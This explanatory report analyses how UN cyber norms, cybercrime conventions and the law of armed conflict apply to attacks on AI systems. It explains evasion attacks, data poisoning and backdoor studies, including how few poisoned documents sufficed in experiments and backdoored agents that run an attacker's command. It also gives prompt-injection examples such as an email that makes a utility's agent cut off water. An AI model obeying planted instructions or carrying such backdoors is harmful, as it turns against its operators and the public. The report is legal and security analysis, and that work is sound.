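# How Cyber, Nuclear and Conventional Arms Rules Apply to Attacks on AI Systems

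## What an attack on an AI system is, and which rules might apply

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it fail, misbehave, leak information or stop. The attacker may be a state, an armed group or a criminal, and may use anything from a printed pattern that causes a camera-based system to misidentify an object to a missile fired at the building that houses the computers. Armed forces now use AI to sort surveillance images, steer drones and suggest targets, and the models, datasets and data centres they rely on often serve civilians too.

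No treaty deals with attacks on AI systems as a class. The rules that might apply are ones that states wrote for other purposes: voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace, the law of armed conflict, treaties on particular weapons, and agreements among nuclear powers. Which of them applies to a given attack depends on facts such as whether the attacker broke into a computer, whether a war had started, and whether the act destroyed anything, and those facts depend on how AI systems work.

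### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. If a customs program rejects undated forms, some line of code contains that rule, and a programmer can find and change it. Developers train a model instead of writing its rules. They set up a structure with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run many examples through it while a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The final weights encode whatever regularities in the data helped produce right answers, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights which regularities those were.

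An image model that recognises trucks uses a statistical rule learned from training pictures, not a definition of a truck. The rule works on pictures that resemble the training pictures, and an attacker can search for pictures on which it fails. An attacker can also change the rule by changing the training data. Neither method requires a stolen password or malicious code on the victim's computer.

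In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of these attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. They add that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, whereas no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and new attacks have broken many of them.

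### Six kinds of attack

Evasion happens after training, while the system is in use. The attacker makes an input, such as a pattern on a vehicle, that the model misreads. Full knowledge of the model makes this easier, but Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers who can only submit queries and see the answers typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker with no access at all can build a substitute model and make an input that fools it, and that input will often fool the target too. The attack doesn't change the target's weights, so the system works again once the pattern is gone. The only traces are the patterned object and perhaps a wrong entry in a log.

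In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern computed to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. They had full access to the classifier and picked "rifle" at random as the target label. They photographed the turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled an unaltered print correctly every time.

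Researchers then turned to clothing. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a shirt pattern that allowed for the wrinkling of cloth on a moving body. It hid the wearer from one person detector in 57% of physical tests, against 18% for an earlier pattern printed on a shirt. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) made shirts, skirts and dresses that worked from several angles. These are old results against old models, so the percentages are of little use for estimating the odds against a current military sensor. Real attackers have also tended to use cruder methods. When researchers examined the images that had caused problems for one commercial phishing detector, they found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of computed patterns.

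Data poisoning happens much earlier, before or during training. The attacker corrupts material that the developer will later collect. For large language models, that material includes much of the public web, so the attacker may never access the developer's machines. Ordinary accuracy tests will catch poisoning that makes the model worse at everything, but probably not poisoning that affects only a few chosen cases. The damage is in the model's weights, so deleting the bad data after training does not undo it. Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, adds that military and civilian users share and reuse datasets, so the harm can spread to systems the attacker had no interest in (*Year Ahead 2026*, 2026, in Articles of War, a blog on the law of armed conflict run from West Point).

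A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, supplying an altered model, or using insider access to the training code. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally on every test that lacks the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that most detection methods assume the trigger is a fixed visual pattern in an image classifier. Their survey also includes a theoretical result that, without some extra assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data.

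Prompt injection targets language models while they are in use. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it is working on as one run of text. Someone who can write on a web page or send an email that the model will read can therefore insert a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. The attack does not change the model's weights. It leaves behind the planted text and the results of whatever the model did because of it, which could be a wrong summary or, if the model has access to files and tools, a leak of private data.

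Theft of weights is closer to ordinary espionage. The thief breaks in or uses an insider, copies a file, and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A slower method is model extraction, in which an attacker learns about a model by querying it. Limits on queries help, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined and well-funded attacker can get around them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and study it at leisure for inputs that fool it, so a theft may be preparation for a later evasion attack.

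A physical strike on a data centre can happen while a model is being trained or used. The attacker needs a weapon and the ability to reach the site, and the strike leaves visible damage. It may not destroy the model, since the owner can keep copies elsewhere. Engineers generally leave physical strikes out when they classify attacks on AI systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven types of attack, none of which is bombing. A lawyer has to include physical strikes because the laws of war have their most developed rules for this kind of act.

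### How much poison a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether poisoning should be measured as a share of the training data, as researchers had done before. By that measure, large models seemed fairly safe. They train on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of it would have to plant an impractical amount.

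The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total. The backdoor was fairly harmless, meant only to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

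The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share in smaller experiments, where the trigger switched a model from English to German. The same was true when the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that shapes how a model responds.

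The number 250 is easy to over-interpret. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the stages in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a stranger's text could get into a training set and whether its effect would survive further training. They simulated planted reader comments, posting nothing live, and estimated that comments could get through collection and filtering on about 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one recent open dataset. They estimated that an attacker would have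 to try between 100,000 and a million pages to land 250 documents, which is within the reach of automated posting. They also trained small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The models picked up the bias, but clean instruction tuning removed much of it, and removed more from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%.

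Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each into an agent, a program that carries out commands on a user's computer. The clean training did not remove the backdoor, which made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. A trigger that occurs naturally in the user's own request set it off at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. A rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant separately reached only 10.5% on the largest. The agents behaved normally on harmless prompts, and their benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor.

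Those success rates required poisoned text making up 0.1% of the training text, far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 short documents, about as much text as the 250 in the earlier study, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. So a durable backdoor that does something useful for an attacker seems to need considerably more poisoned text than a crude one.

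The findings on model size may conflict because the teams planted different things. A large model could retain a fixed response to a fixed cue more easily than a mild preference spread over many answers. That is a guess, though, and all of these models are much smaller than the leading ones. In all three studies, the attacker never enters the developer's network, which matters for any law that depends on whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation.

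### Six example attacks

1. An army paints its trucks with a pattern that causes an enemy drone's recognition model to miss them. The drone works normally in every other respect, and a person watching the same video would see the trucks.
2. In peacetime, an intelligence service plants corrupted images in a public dataset that it expects a rival's military contractors to use. The rival trains a targeting model on them and discovers the fault two years later, in combat.
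3. A convoy of soldiers sends out a false signal that leads the enemy's surveillance AI to class it as a medical transport. The enemy holds its fire, and the soldiers use the respite to attack.
4. Hackers working for a state get into a foreign AI company's network and make small changes to a large training run, so that the finished model is weaker than it should be. The company loses months of work and blames its own engineers.
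5. During a war, a missile hits a commercial data centre that runs one army's targeting software alongside hospital records and bank payments. All of them stop.
6. An attacker feeds false data to the AI that helps a nuclear power's early-warning centre tell missile launches from false alarms. Officers see a launch that is not happening, or miss a real one, with minutes to decide.

Something close to the data-centre case happened in March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf amid claims that commercial cloud services might be supporting AI-assisted targeting. Buzatu (2026) examines these strikes in *Bombing Clouds*. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) openly advocates something like the peacetime dataset case, urging the United States to poison adversaries' military AI by covert action. Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether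 international law would allow cyber sabotage of the datasets behind China's AI research. The convoy case is adapted from the opening scenario of White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. The painted trucks case extends the clothing experiments to a battlefield, and the sabotaged training run and the misled warning centre are hypothetical.

### AI as weapon, AI as target, and three families of rules

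Much of the debate over military AI concerns its use as a weapon: whether a machine may choose whom to shoot, and who answers for its mistakes. When AI is the target, the question is what an adversary may do to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security* observes that the spread of military AI creates the incentive to attack it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military systems will probably share the weaknesses of all other AI systems, and that traditional arms control is unprepared for those weaknesses.

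One incident can raise both questions. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), published by Articles of War, Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a hypothetical army that occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its opponent hands out turtle figurines to civilians at the market, and the guns misidentify the figurines as rifles and open fire. The guns did the killing, but they were also the target of a deception by people who never controlled them.

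Three families of rules might apply to such acts. Cyber rules consist chiefly of eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour, endorsed by UN member states, and treaties on cybercrime. They deal with the misuse of computers and networks, mostly outside war. Conventional arms rules include weapons treaties, export controls and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL has detailed rules on targeting, but many of them apply only to an "attack" in the narrow sense of an act of violence against the adversary, which excludes much of what an engineer would call an attack. Nuclear rules are agreements about warheads, missiles, tests and crisis communication, and they cover AI only where it is involved in those things. Which rules apply can depend as much on when an act happens as on what it involves. White argues in Articles of War that IHL deals fairly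 well with data poisoning during a war, but that the poisoning usually happens before any war, and that a later armed conflict does not bring the earlier act under IHL.

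## United Nations cyber norms and cybercrime treaties

The most relevant peacetime rules are the eleven UN norms, which are not legally binding, and two cybercrime conventions. The conventions legally oblige the states that join them only to punish individuals and help one another investigate. Diplomats negotiated the norms and conventions largely with hacking in mind, but an attacker who poisons public data or hides instructions in a web page may not hack anything.

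### Where the eleven norms came from

In 1998, Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks). *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) describes the six small groups of government experts that then took up the subject. The first group ended in 2004 without a report, the fourth agreed on the eleven norms in 2015, and the fifth failed in 2017. The work then split between a sixth expert group and a working group open to every state. Both ended in 2021 with consensus reports that reaffirmed the norms, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

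A second working group finished in July 2025. Its final report is the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), better known as A/80/257. The General Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 1 December 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. In the report, states repeat that the norms are voluntary and do not restrict anything that international law allows. A state accused of breaking a norm can therefore answer that its operation was lawful. That answer is hard to refute for covert peacetime operations against AI, because their legality depends on disputed rules about sovereignty and non-intervention.

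The norms that could apply to attacks on AI cover critical infrastructure, supply chains, vulnerability reporting and the use of a state's territory. Several others concern cooperation, human rights or the protection of emergency response teams.

### When an AI system is critical infrastructure

Norm (f) comes closest to a ban on attacks. States should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and deliberately damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The reference to international law weakens the norm considerably, because the norm covers only acts that already break some other rule. It therefore adds political weight to an existing duty more than it creates a new one.

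Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, as states affirmed twice in the 2025 UN General Assembly report. Some delegations in the working group proposed defining the term, but others resisted, as Persi Paoli and colleagues describe. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a July 2026 debate, includes examples of how national practice differs. South Africa's delegate described a 2019 law that covers infrastructure vital to the economy, national security, public safety or essential services. Ghana has identified thirteen sectors, and a new Canadian law imposes duties on designated operators in finance, telecommunications and energy.

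An AI model is critical infrastructure if the state concerned decides that it is. It could also qualify as part of infrastructure the state has already listed. For example, a model that balances a power grid is part of the grid. A general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't qualify on its own today, though a government could add one to its list once enough hospitals and banks depended on it. Governments don't have to publish their lists, so an attacker may not know what is on them.

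The poisoned dataset, in which an intelligence service plants corrupted images for a rival's military contractors to find, mostly falls outside norm (f). The damaged model picks targets for an army and provides no service to the public. The United States has long counted its defence industry as a critical sector, so an American contractor might qualify as critical infrastructure and still not provide a service to the public. If a hospital happened to train a model on the same images, the harm to patients would be a side effect, which a norm about intentional damage probably does not cover.

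Whether norm (f) applies to a prompt injection depends on what the model does as a result. Suppose a water company has an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and adjusts the pumps, and a state's hackers send it an email with a hidden instruction that cuts off a city's water. Norm (f) applies to this attack just as it would to one using a stolen password, because its wording does not depend on the method. If the same email only makes the agent forward the engineers' correspondence, the norm does not apply, because the water keeps running and ordinary espionage falls outside the norm.

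### Hidden functions, vulnerabilities and territory

Norm (i) looks like the best match for a backdoor. Under it, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the ICT supply chain and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A backdoor in a model is hidden, harmful and arguably a function. But much of the concern about hidden functions is about vendors. In the July debate on threats, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Russia's delegate complained of backdoors that developers build into products for intelligence agencies without telling users. In the poisoned dataset case, the developer is a victim, and a public dataset often has no vendor. The norm is even harder to apply to poison that only makes a model worse at recognising tanks, because that is a defect rather than a function.

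The norm also calls for effort and contains no outright ban. A state can follow it by promoting good practice among its suppliers, such as the 2025 report's examples of common standards, shared experience and security from the design stage. Governments could extend these measures to training data, for instance by expecting developers to record where each image came from. Since a state should be preventing hidden functions, it can be inferred that it should not plant them itself, but the norm does not state this explicitly.

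The supply-chain provision of norm (i) fits prompt injection poorly, because the product is intact when delivered and the hostile text comes later. Norm (i) also mentions the spread of malicious "techniques", which might include prompt injection, although the technique can be as simple as writing a sentence in plain English.

Under norm (j), states should encourage people to report ICT vulnerabilities responsibly and should share the available remedies. This assumes that someone can describe the flaw and someone else can fix it. A researcher who finds corrupted images in a public dataset can report them, and the maintainers can delete them, but this is too late for developers who have already trained on the images. For prompt injection, reporting one malicious sentence achieves little, since the attacker can reword it. Limiting the model's permissions is a more useful remedy.

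Norm (j) does not require a state to reveal a vulnerability it would rather exploit. An intelligence service that knows how to fool a rival's drones can keep the method secret while encouraging everyone else to report vulnerabilities. Persi Paoli and colleagues list the stockpiling of vulnerabilities among the subjects that delegates to the first working group debated and then toned down in the agreed text.

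Under norm (c), a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs. Strictly speaking, such acts are breaches of international law attributable to a state, so the norm would not cover criminals working for themselves. Ukraine reads the norm more broadly, as a duty of due diligence that extends to ransomware gangs. Japan holds that due diligence is already an obligation under international law.

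The main obstacle with a poisoned dataset is knowledge, because officials in the country whose servers host it would have no reason to suspect a few hundred images among millions. Knowledge is easier to establish for a web page with a hidden instruction, because the victim can send the host government the address. If the injection hits critical infrastructure, states should also respond, under norm (h), to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity coming from their territory. The host might still reply that publishing a sentence is not a wrongful act. Whether it is would depend on what the sentence caused.

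### AI in the UN's permanent cyber forum

The 2025 UN General Assembly report explicitly but briefly addresses the protection of AI. States "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems" and of "the data used to train AI models". This sentence appears in the chapter on threats, where the only recommendation is to keep discussing threats and possible cooperative measures. The preceding sentence is about how attackers can use AI to write malware and make deepfakes.

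The working group had begun to discuss AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Persi Paoli and colleagues record that some delegations raised bias in training data, a problem related to data poisoning but without an attacker. China, Russia and Nicaragua, which spoke for a group of states, objected that parts of the discussion strayed into the work of other UN bodies.

The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent forum open to all UN members. It held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026, where speakers mostly treated AI as a tool for attackers. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that staff prepared with AI tools and then checked, records that delegates called AI a "force multiplier" that speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, improves phishing and helps less skilled attackers. Some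 delegations also worried about data centres, undersea cables and satellites.

Iran made the most direct complaint about AI as a target. Its delegate said that coordinated cyber and physical attacks in February 2026 had hit telecommunications sites, data centres and "artificial intelligence infrastructure", and blamed the United States and Israel. Israel replied that its operations complied with international law. The exchange, recorded in the United Nations transcript, concerned buildings and networks, not corrupted models. INTERPOL's representative remarked in passing that AI was creating new targets. Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* went further and asked states to recognise that AI tools themselves have "glaring security vulnerabilities".

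Two thematic groups are due to continue the work on 7–11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). One, co-facilitated by Australia and Egypt, will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. The other, under Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the basic capacities that states need to protect critical infrastructure and carry out the agreed framework. South Africa and Malawi want the first group to examine norms (f), (g) and (h), which all concern critical infrastructure. States could discuss a poisoned AI model in a power grid under that agenda, but it would be much harder to include one in a weapon.

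The thematic groups can send draft recommendations to the annual plenary but cannot make decisions. They may also lack expertise. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis of the July session, reports that objections from states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied for accreditation. Accreditation governs access to the plenary, and states still disagree about whether the same limits apply to experts in the thematic groups.

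### A binding treaty or the existing norms

NAIIS, a Russian information-security association, reports that the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements in July. The association wants new obligations that draw on a proposed UN Convention on International Information Security, and argues that these obligations would help protect supply chains and curb malicious software.

Cuba made the fullest case for a treaty in the United Nations transcript of the norms debate. Its delegate argued that compliance with voluntary norms depends on political will, that attacks keep increasing despite the norms, and that powerful states can interpret "good behaviour" to suit themselves. The delegate also said that the early expert groups did not include every UN member, and called for a broad treaty with permanent monitoring.

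The United States rejected a binding agreement outright. Its delegate said that one was impossible while some members were carrying out malicious cyber operations against others, and that the forum should not search for "gaps that do not exist". The European Union, Portugal and the Pacific Islands Forum also want states to apply the norms they already have. For small countries, the argument is partly about resources. Tonga, where a ransomware gang encrypted the national health records in 2025, said that every hour spent on new language left less time to help states apply the existing language. Ukraine pointed out that the UN Charter is binding but has not restrained Russia.

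Ukraine's reply shows that a treaty does not guarantee compliance, but few of its supporters would claim that it does. A binding rule can still matter after a violation, because it gives the injured state a legal claim and, under some conditions, a right to take countermeasures. Cuba's demand for monitoring would be difficult to meet, because inspectors would have trouble finding the origin of a few hundred poisoned documents, whether or not the rule against planting them was binding.

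The debate over whether to make the norms binding or implement them better does not address the main gap for attacks on AI, which is the norms' scope. Even as a treaty article, norm (f) would not cover a poisoned military dataset, and better implementation would leave out the same cases. Whether to extend the norms is the more relevant question. Brazil's delegate said that states could develop new norms while implementing the old ones, and that the existing norms had lasted because they focus on actions rather than specific technologies. That is a fair defence when an attack on AI has a familiar result, such as a cut in the water supply, but it is weaker when the action itself, publishing data, looks harmless.

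China, which had earlier questioned the place of AI in these talks, now wants new norms on data security and on AI's effect on cybersecurity. It also proposed that states not steal key data from one another's critical infrastructure, which would go beyond norm (f). Iran also wants additional norms on data security. None of these proposals clearly covers corrupted training data, though drafters could include it in a data-security norm. Researchers at UNIDIR have separately suggested extending the cyber norms to military AI.

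Quick change is unlikely because the forum works by consensus, which EU Cyber Direct describes as a de facto veto for every state, and reviews its own arrangements only in the fifth year of each cycle. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (2026) acknowledges that governing AI and cybersecurity together "does not clearly fit" the existing framework and that the gap needs more discussion.

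### Theft of weights under the cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty open to other states, dates from 2001 and took effect in July 2004. It has around eighty parties, including the United States and Japan but not Russia or China. The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian initiative. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about seventy states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia, China and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. It is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. In early 2026 it was still far short of forty ratifications.

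Both treaties require their parties to criminalize certain acts, and the UN text follows Budapest closely on the central ones. Illegal access means intentionally entering all or part of a computer system "without right", or roughly, without permission or other legal authority. Data interference means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing someone's data without right. System interference means seriously hindering a computer's functioning by entering, altering or deleting data.

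Model weights are computer data under both treaties, and a thief who breaks into a company's servers over a network to copy them commits illegal access. Neither treaty has a general offence of copying data, so the theft is harder to prosecute when the thief is an employee who already has permission to open the file. Parties may have to rely on trade-secret law or on a narrow reading of what the employee had a right to access. Model extraction is harder still to prosecute under the treaties, since the attacker may only send queries through a paid account.

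The sabotaged training run is the easiest case. The hackers enter the AI company's network and alter data, both without right. If the changes ruin the run, the hackers may also have committed system interference.

### Poisoned data and misleading inputs as crimes

An attacker who uploads corrupted images to a public collection does not enter a system without right, because the collection accepts uploads. The attacker also does not delete or alter anyone else's data. The weights change later, when the developer downloads the images and trains on them. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker altered the weights indirectly and on purpose, just as someone who mails a poisoned parcel is responsible for harm to the person who opens it. The defence would answer that the developer chose to train on unchecked material from strangers. Neither treaty settles this question. Data interference would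 clearly apply if the attacker had broken into the host's server and replaced existing images.

The definition of system interference includes entering data, but the result must be a serious hindrance to the computer's functioning. The standard example is a flood of traffic that knocks a server offline. A backdoored model runs at full speed and answers nearly everything correctly, so serious hindrance is hard to show. The painted trucks raise the same problem, because the attacker only applies paint and the drone's computer is not hindered at all.

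Whether prompt injection fits a cybercrime offence depends on what the injected instruction does. If a hidden instruction makes an agent send private files to the attacker, the attacker has used the agent to enter a system he had no right to enter and obtain material from it. Courts could reasonably treat that as illegal access, as they can when an intruder types database commands into a website's search box. An instruction that makes the agent delete files resembles data interference. If the instruction only makes a model write a misleading summary, neither offence fits well.

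Fraud offences close part of the gap. Under both conventions, it is a crime to cause someone a loss of property by entering data with the dishonest aim of financial gain. That covers a hidden instruction that causes an AI payment agent to send money. The UN convention also covers deception through a computer system, but only where the deception causes a *person* to act. These offences would not cover an intelligence service that tries to make a rival's targeting model fail, because it is not seeking financial gain.

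States can criminalise more than the treaties require, so a country could make it an offence to poison training data. It could then ask other parties for electronic evidence, such as a dataset host's upload records. Under both conventions, however, the other country can in many cases refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law. It can also refuse on grounds of national security, and is likely to do so when the suspect works for its intelligence service.

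## Covert sabotage of AI in peacetime

Cybercrime treaties deal with the people who carry out an attack. General international law, mainly the UN Charter and the customary rules that bind every state, determines whether the state behind them has broken the law. These rules protect a state's sovereignty and forbid other states to intervene in its affairs or use force against it. A victim that invokes any of them must also show that another state was responsible.

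Different parts of this law are hard to apply to two of the example attacks. In the poisoned dataset case, nobody breaks into anything, and the fault appears only two years later. In the sabotaged training run, a state's hackers break into a company's network, but the only result is a weaker model.

### Sovereignty

Every state has authority over the computers on its territory, but states disagree about whether a cyber operation breaks the law simply by infringing that authority. The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that it does not, because it sees sovereignty as a principle behind other rules. In its view, a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules, such as the ban on intervention. France counts any cyberattack by another state on French systems, and any effects produced on French territory by digital means, as a breach of sovereignty. The African Union took a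 similar position on unauthorised access in 2024.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, takes a middle position. Its experts agreed that causing physical damage in another state breaches that state's sovereignty. They also agreed that causing a loss of function can be a breach, but they could not agree on how much loss is needed. Interfering with an inherently governmental function, such as national defence, could be a breach even if it caused no damage.

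On the French and African view, the sabotage of the training run was unlawful as soon as the hackers got in, while on the British view entry alone broke no rule. On the middle view, the company's government would have to argue that a disappointing model is a loss of function. That would be hard, because every computer in the building still works and the model does too, to some extent.

An argument based on unauthorised entry is even harder to make about the poisoned dataset, because nobody entered without permission. The victim's own contractor brought the images into the country, possibly from a server in a third state. The victim could better argue that the sabotage interfered with its national defence. But that interference begins only when the army starts to rely on the model, so for two years the victim would have no breach to complain of, even if it knew about the images.

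### Intervention and coercion

A state may not intervene in matters that international law leaves another state free to decide (its *domaine réservé*). The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that such intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive. How a country equips its army is clearly one of these matters, but it is less clear that a private company's chatbot is.

Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, apply this rule to data poisoning in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, where they ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI research. They argue that whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome, not on the kind of data or the act of corrupting it. The operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected prerogative. They recommend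 judging case by case because there is little state practice.

Whether covert sabotage is coercive can depend on whether coercion means dictating a state's choice or taking away its prerogative. An intelligence service that poisons a dataset makes no demand. It wants the rival to carry on as planned, unaware of the problem, and it is odd to say that someone was coerced into doing what he was going to do anyway. But a government that decided to give its army a working targeting model, and got a broken one, has lost control over its own decision whether or not it knows. The United Kingdom moved towards this wider reading in 2022, when its attorney general said that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific act that the victim was forced into. The United Kingdom may therefore be fairly strict about coercion, although it is the state most relaxed about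 sovereignty.

Because this test depends on intention, an act can in principle meet it even if the harm comes late. But intention is hard to prove. Two years later, a victim with a few hundred mislabelled images would have to show that someone planted them to break a targeting model, when public datasets also contain many accidental labelling errors.

Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations could impede China's AI research without crossing any threshold in international law, though they say they are not advocating such operations. Their article discusses the bans on force and intervention but not sovereignty. A government that shares the French view would therefore reject their conclusion, at least for operations that involve breaking into systems.

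### Force and delayed harm

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The exceptions are consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack. Lawyers usually judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical one. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, a use of force. But Corn and Jensen point out that no state has said so, and they think data poisoning is unlikely ever to qualify.

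They are almost certainly right about the sabotaged training run, which wastes money and time but hurts nobody. The poisoned dataset is a harder case because people may eventually die. If the corrupted model fails during a peacetime exercise and a drone fires on its own side, the effects look like those of a weapon. But between the upload and the deaths, a contractor chose the dataset, engineers tested the model, and officers approved it. Such a case would depend on intention and causation, which *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) discusses.

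Even if a court traced the deaths to the upload, the victim would struggle to justify responding with force. Self-defence is meant to stop an attack that is under way or imminent, and the upload of the images ended long ago. If the fault first appears in combat, as in the original example, the two states are already fighting, and any dispute over who used force first will probably concern a more visible act than the upload. A response might have been useful when the images were uploaded, but there were no effects to measure then.

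### Stolen weights and the tolerance of spying

International law has almost no rules on peacetime espionage. States outlaw it at home and expel one another's spies, but they continue to spy. Theft of model weights fits this pattern well, since it involves no damage, no use of force and normally no coercion. If the thief broke into a network to get the weights, France could call the entry a breach of sovereignty. That argument would be weaker if an employee copied them onto a drive.

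The one relevant political promise between states dates from 2015, when the United States and China agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by cyber means to give its companies a commercial advantage. The G20 adopted similar language that year. The promise does not cover theft for military or intelligence purposes. This distinction makes some sense for the blueprint of a jet engine or a submarine, but less for the weights of a general-purpose model, which could help both an army plan operations and a company sell software.

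Corn and Jensen argue that, as with espionage, no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and that states have long carried out sabotage outside war. They cite the Black Tom explosion of 1916, when German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbour while the United States was neutral. They also cite faulty software that the United States passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, which they say caused a pipeline disaster, though others doubt that the disaster happened as told.

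The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a customary right requires states to believe that the law allows what they are doing, and states that sabotage others in secret usually deny having done so. In the Black Tom case, a claims commission that the United States and Germany had set up after the war also held Germany responsible in 1939, twenty-three years after the explosion. That gives some hope to victims whose harm appears late, though the American investigators knew about the explosion from the first night.

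### Attribution

A victim has to establish who did the act and then connect that person to a state. The rules for the second step are fairly clear. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including uploads by its intelligence officers. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) explains that a state is also responsible for the acts of others whom it instructs, directs or controls. The acts of a contractor or a patriotic hacker therefore count only if the victim can show instructions, direction or control, and states rarely leave written orders as evidence.

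Identifying the person responsible is the greater problem for AI sabotage. In the training-run case, the company never suspects an attack, so nobody looks for an attacker. In the dataset case, the evidence is a logged upload, but the uploader may have opened the account under a false name and the host may have deleted the logs. International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a wrongdoer stop or pay compensation, but only against the state that was responsible. A victim state that takes them against the wrong state therefore breaks the law itself.

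Secrecy also makes it hard to deter sabotage by threatening punishment. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, notes that a large missile strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and even assassinations could remain covert. A saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation.

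### Samuel White and the Martens Clause

Samuel White, writing in Articles of War, is concerned with the period before a war, when IHL does not yet restrain data poisoning. Human rights law might restrain some operations that foreseeably harm civilians, but it has limited reach abroad and protects individuals, so it does not restrain most sabotage of military systems.

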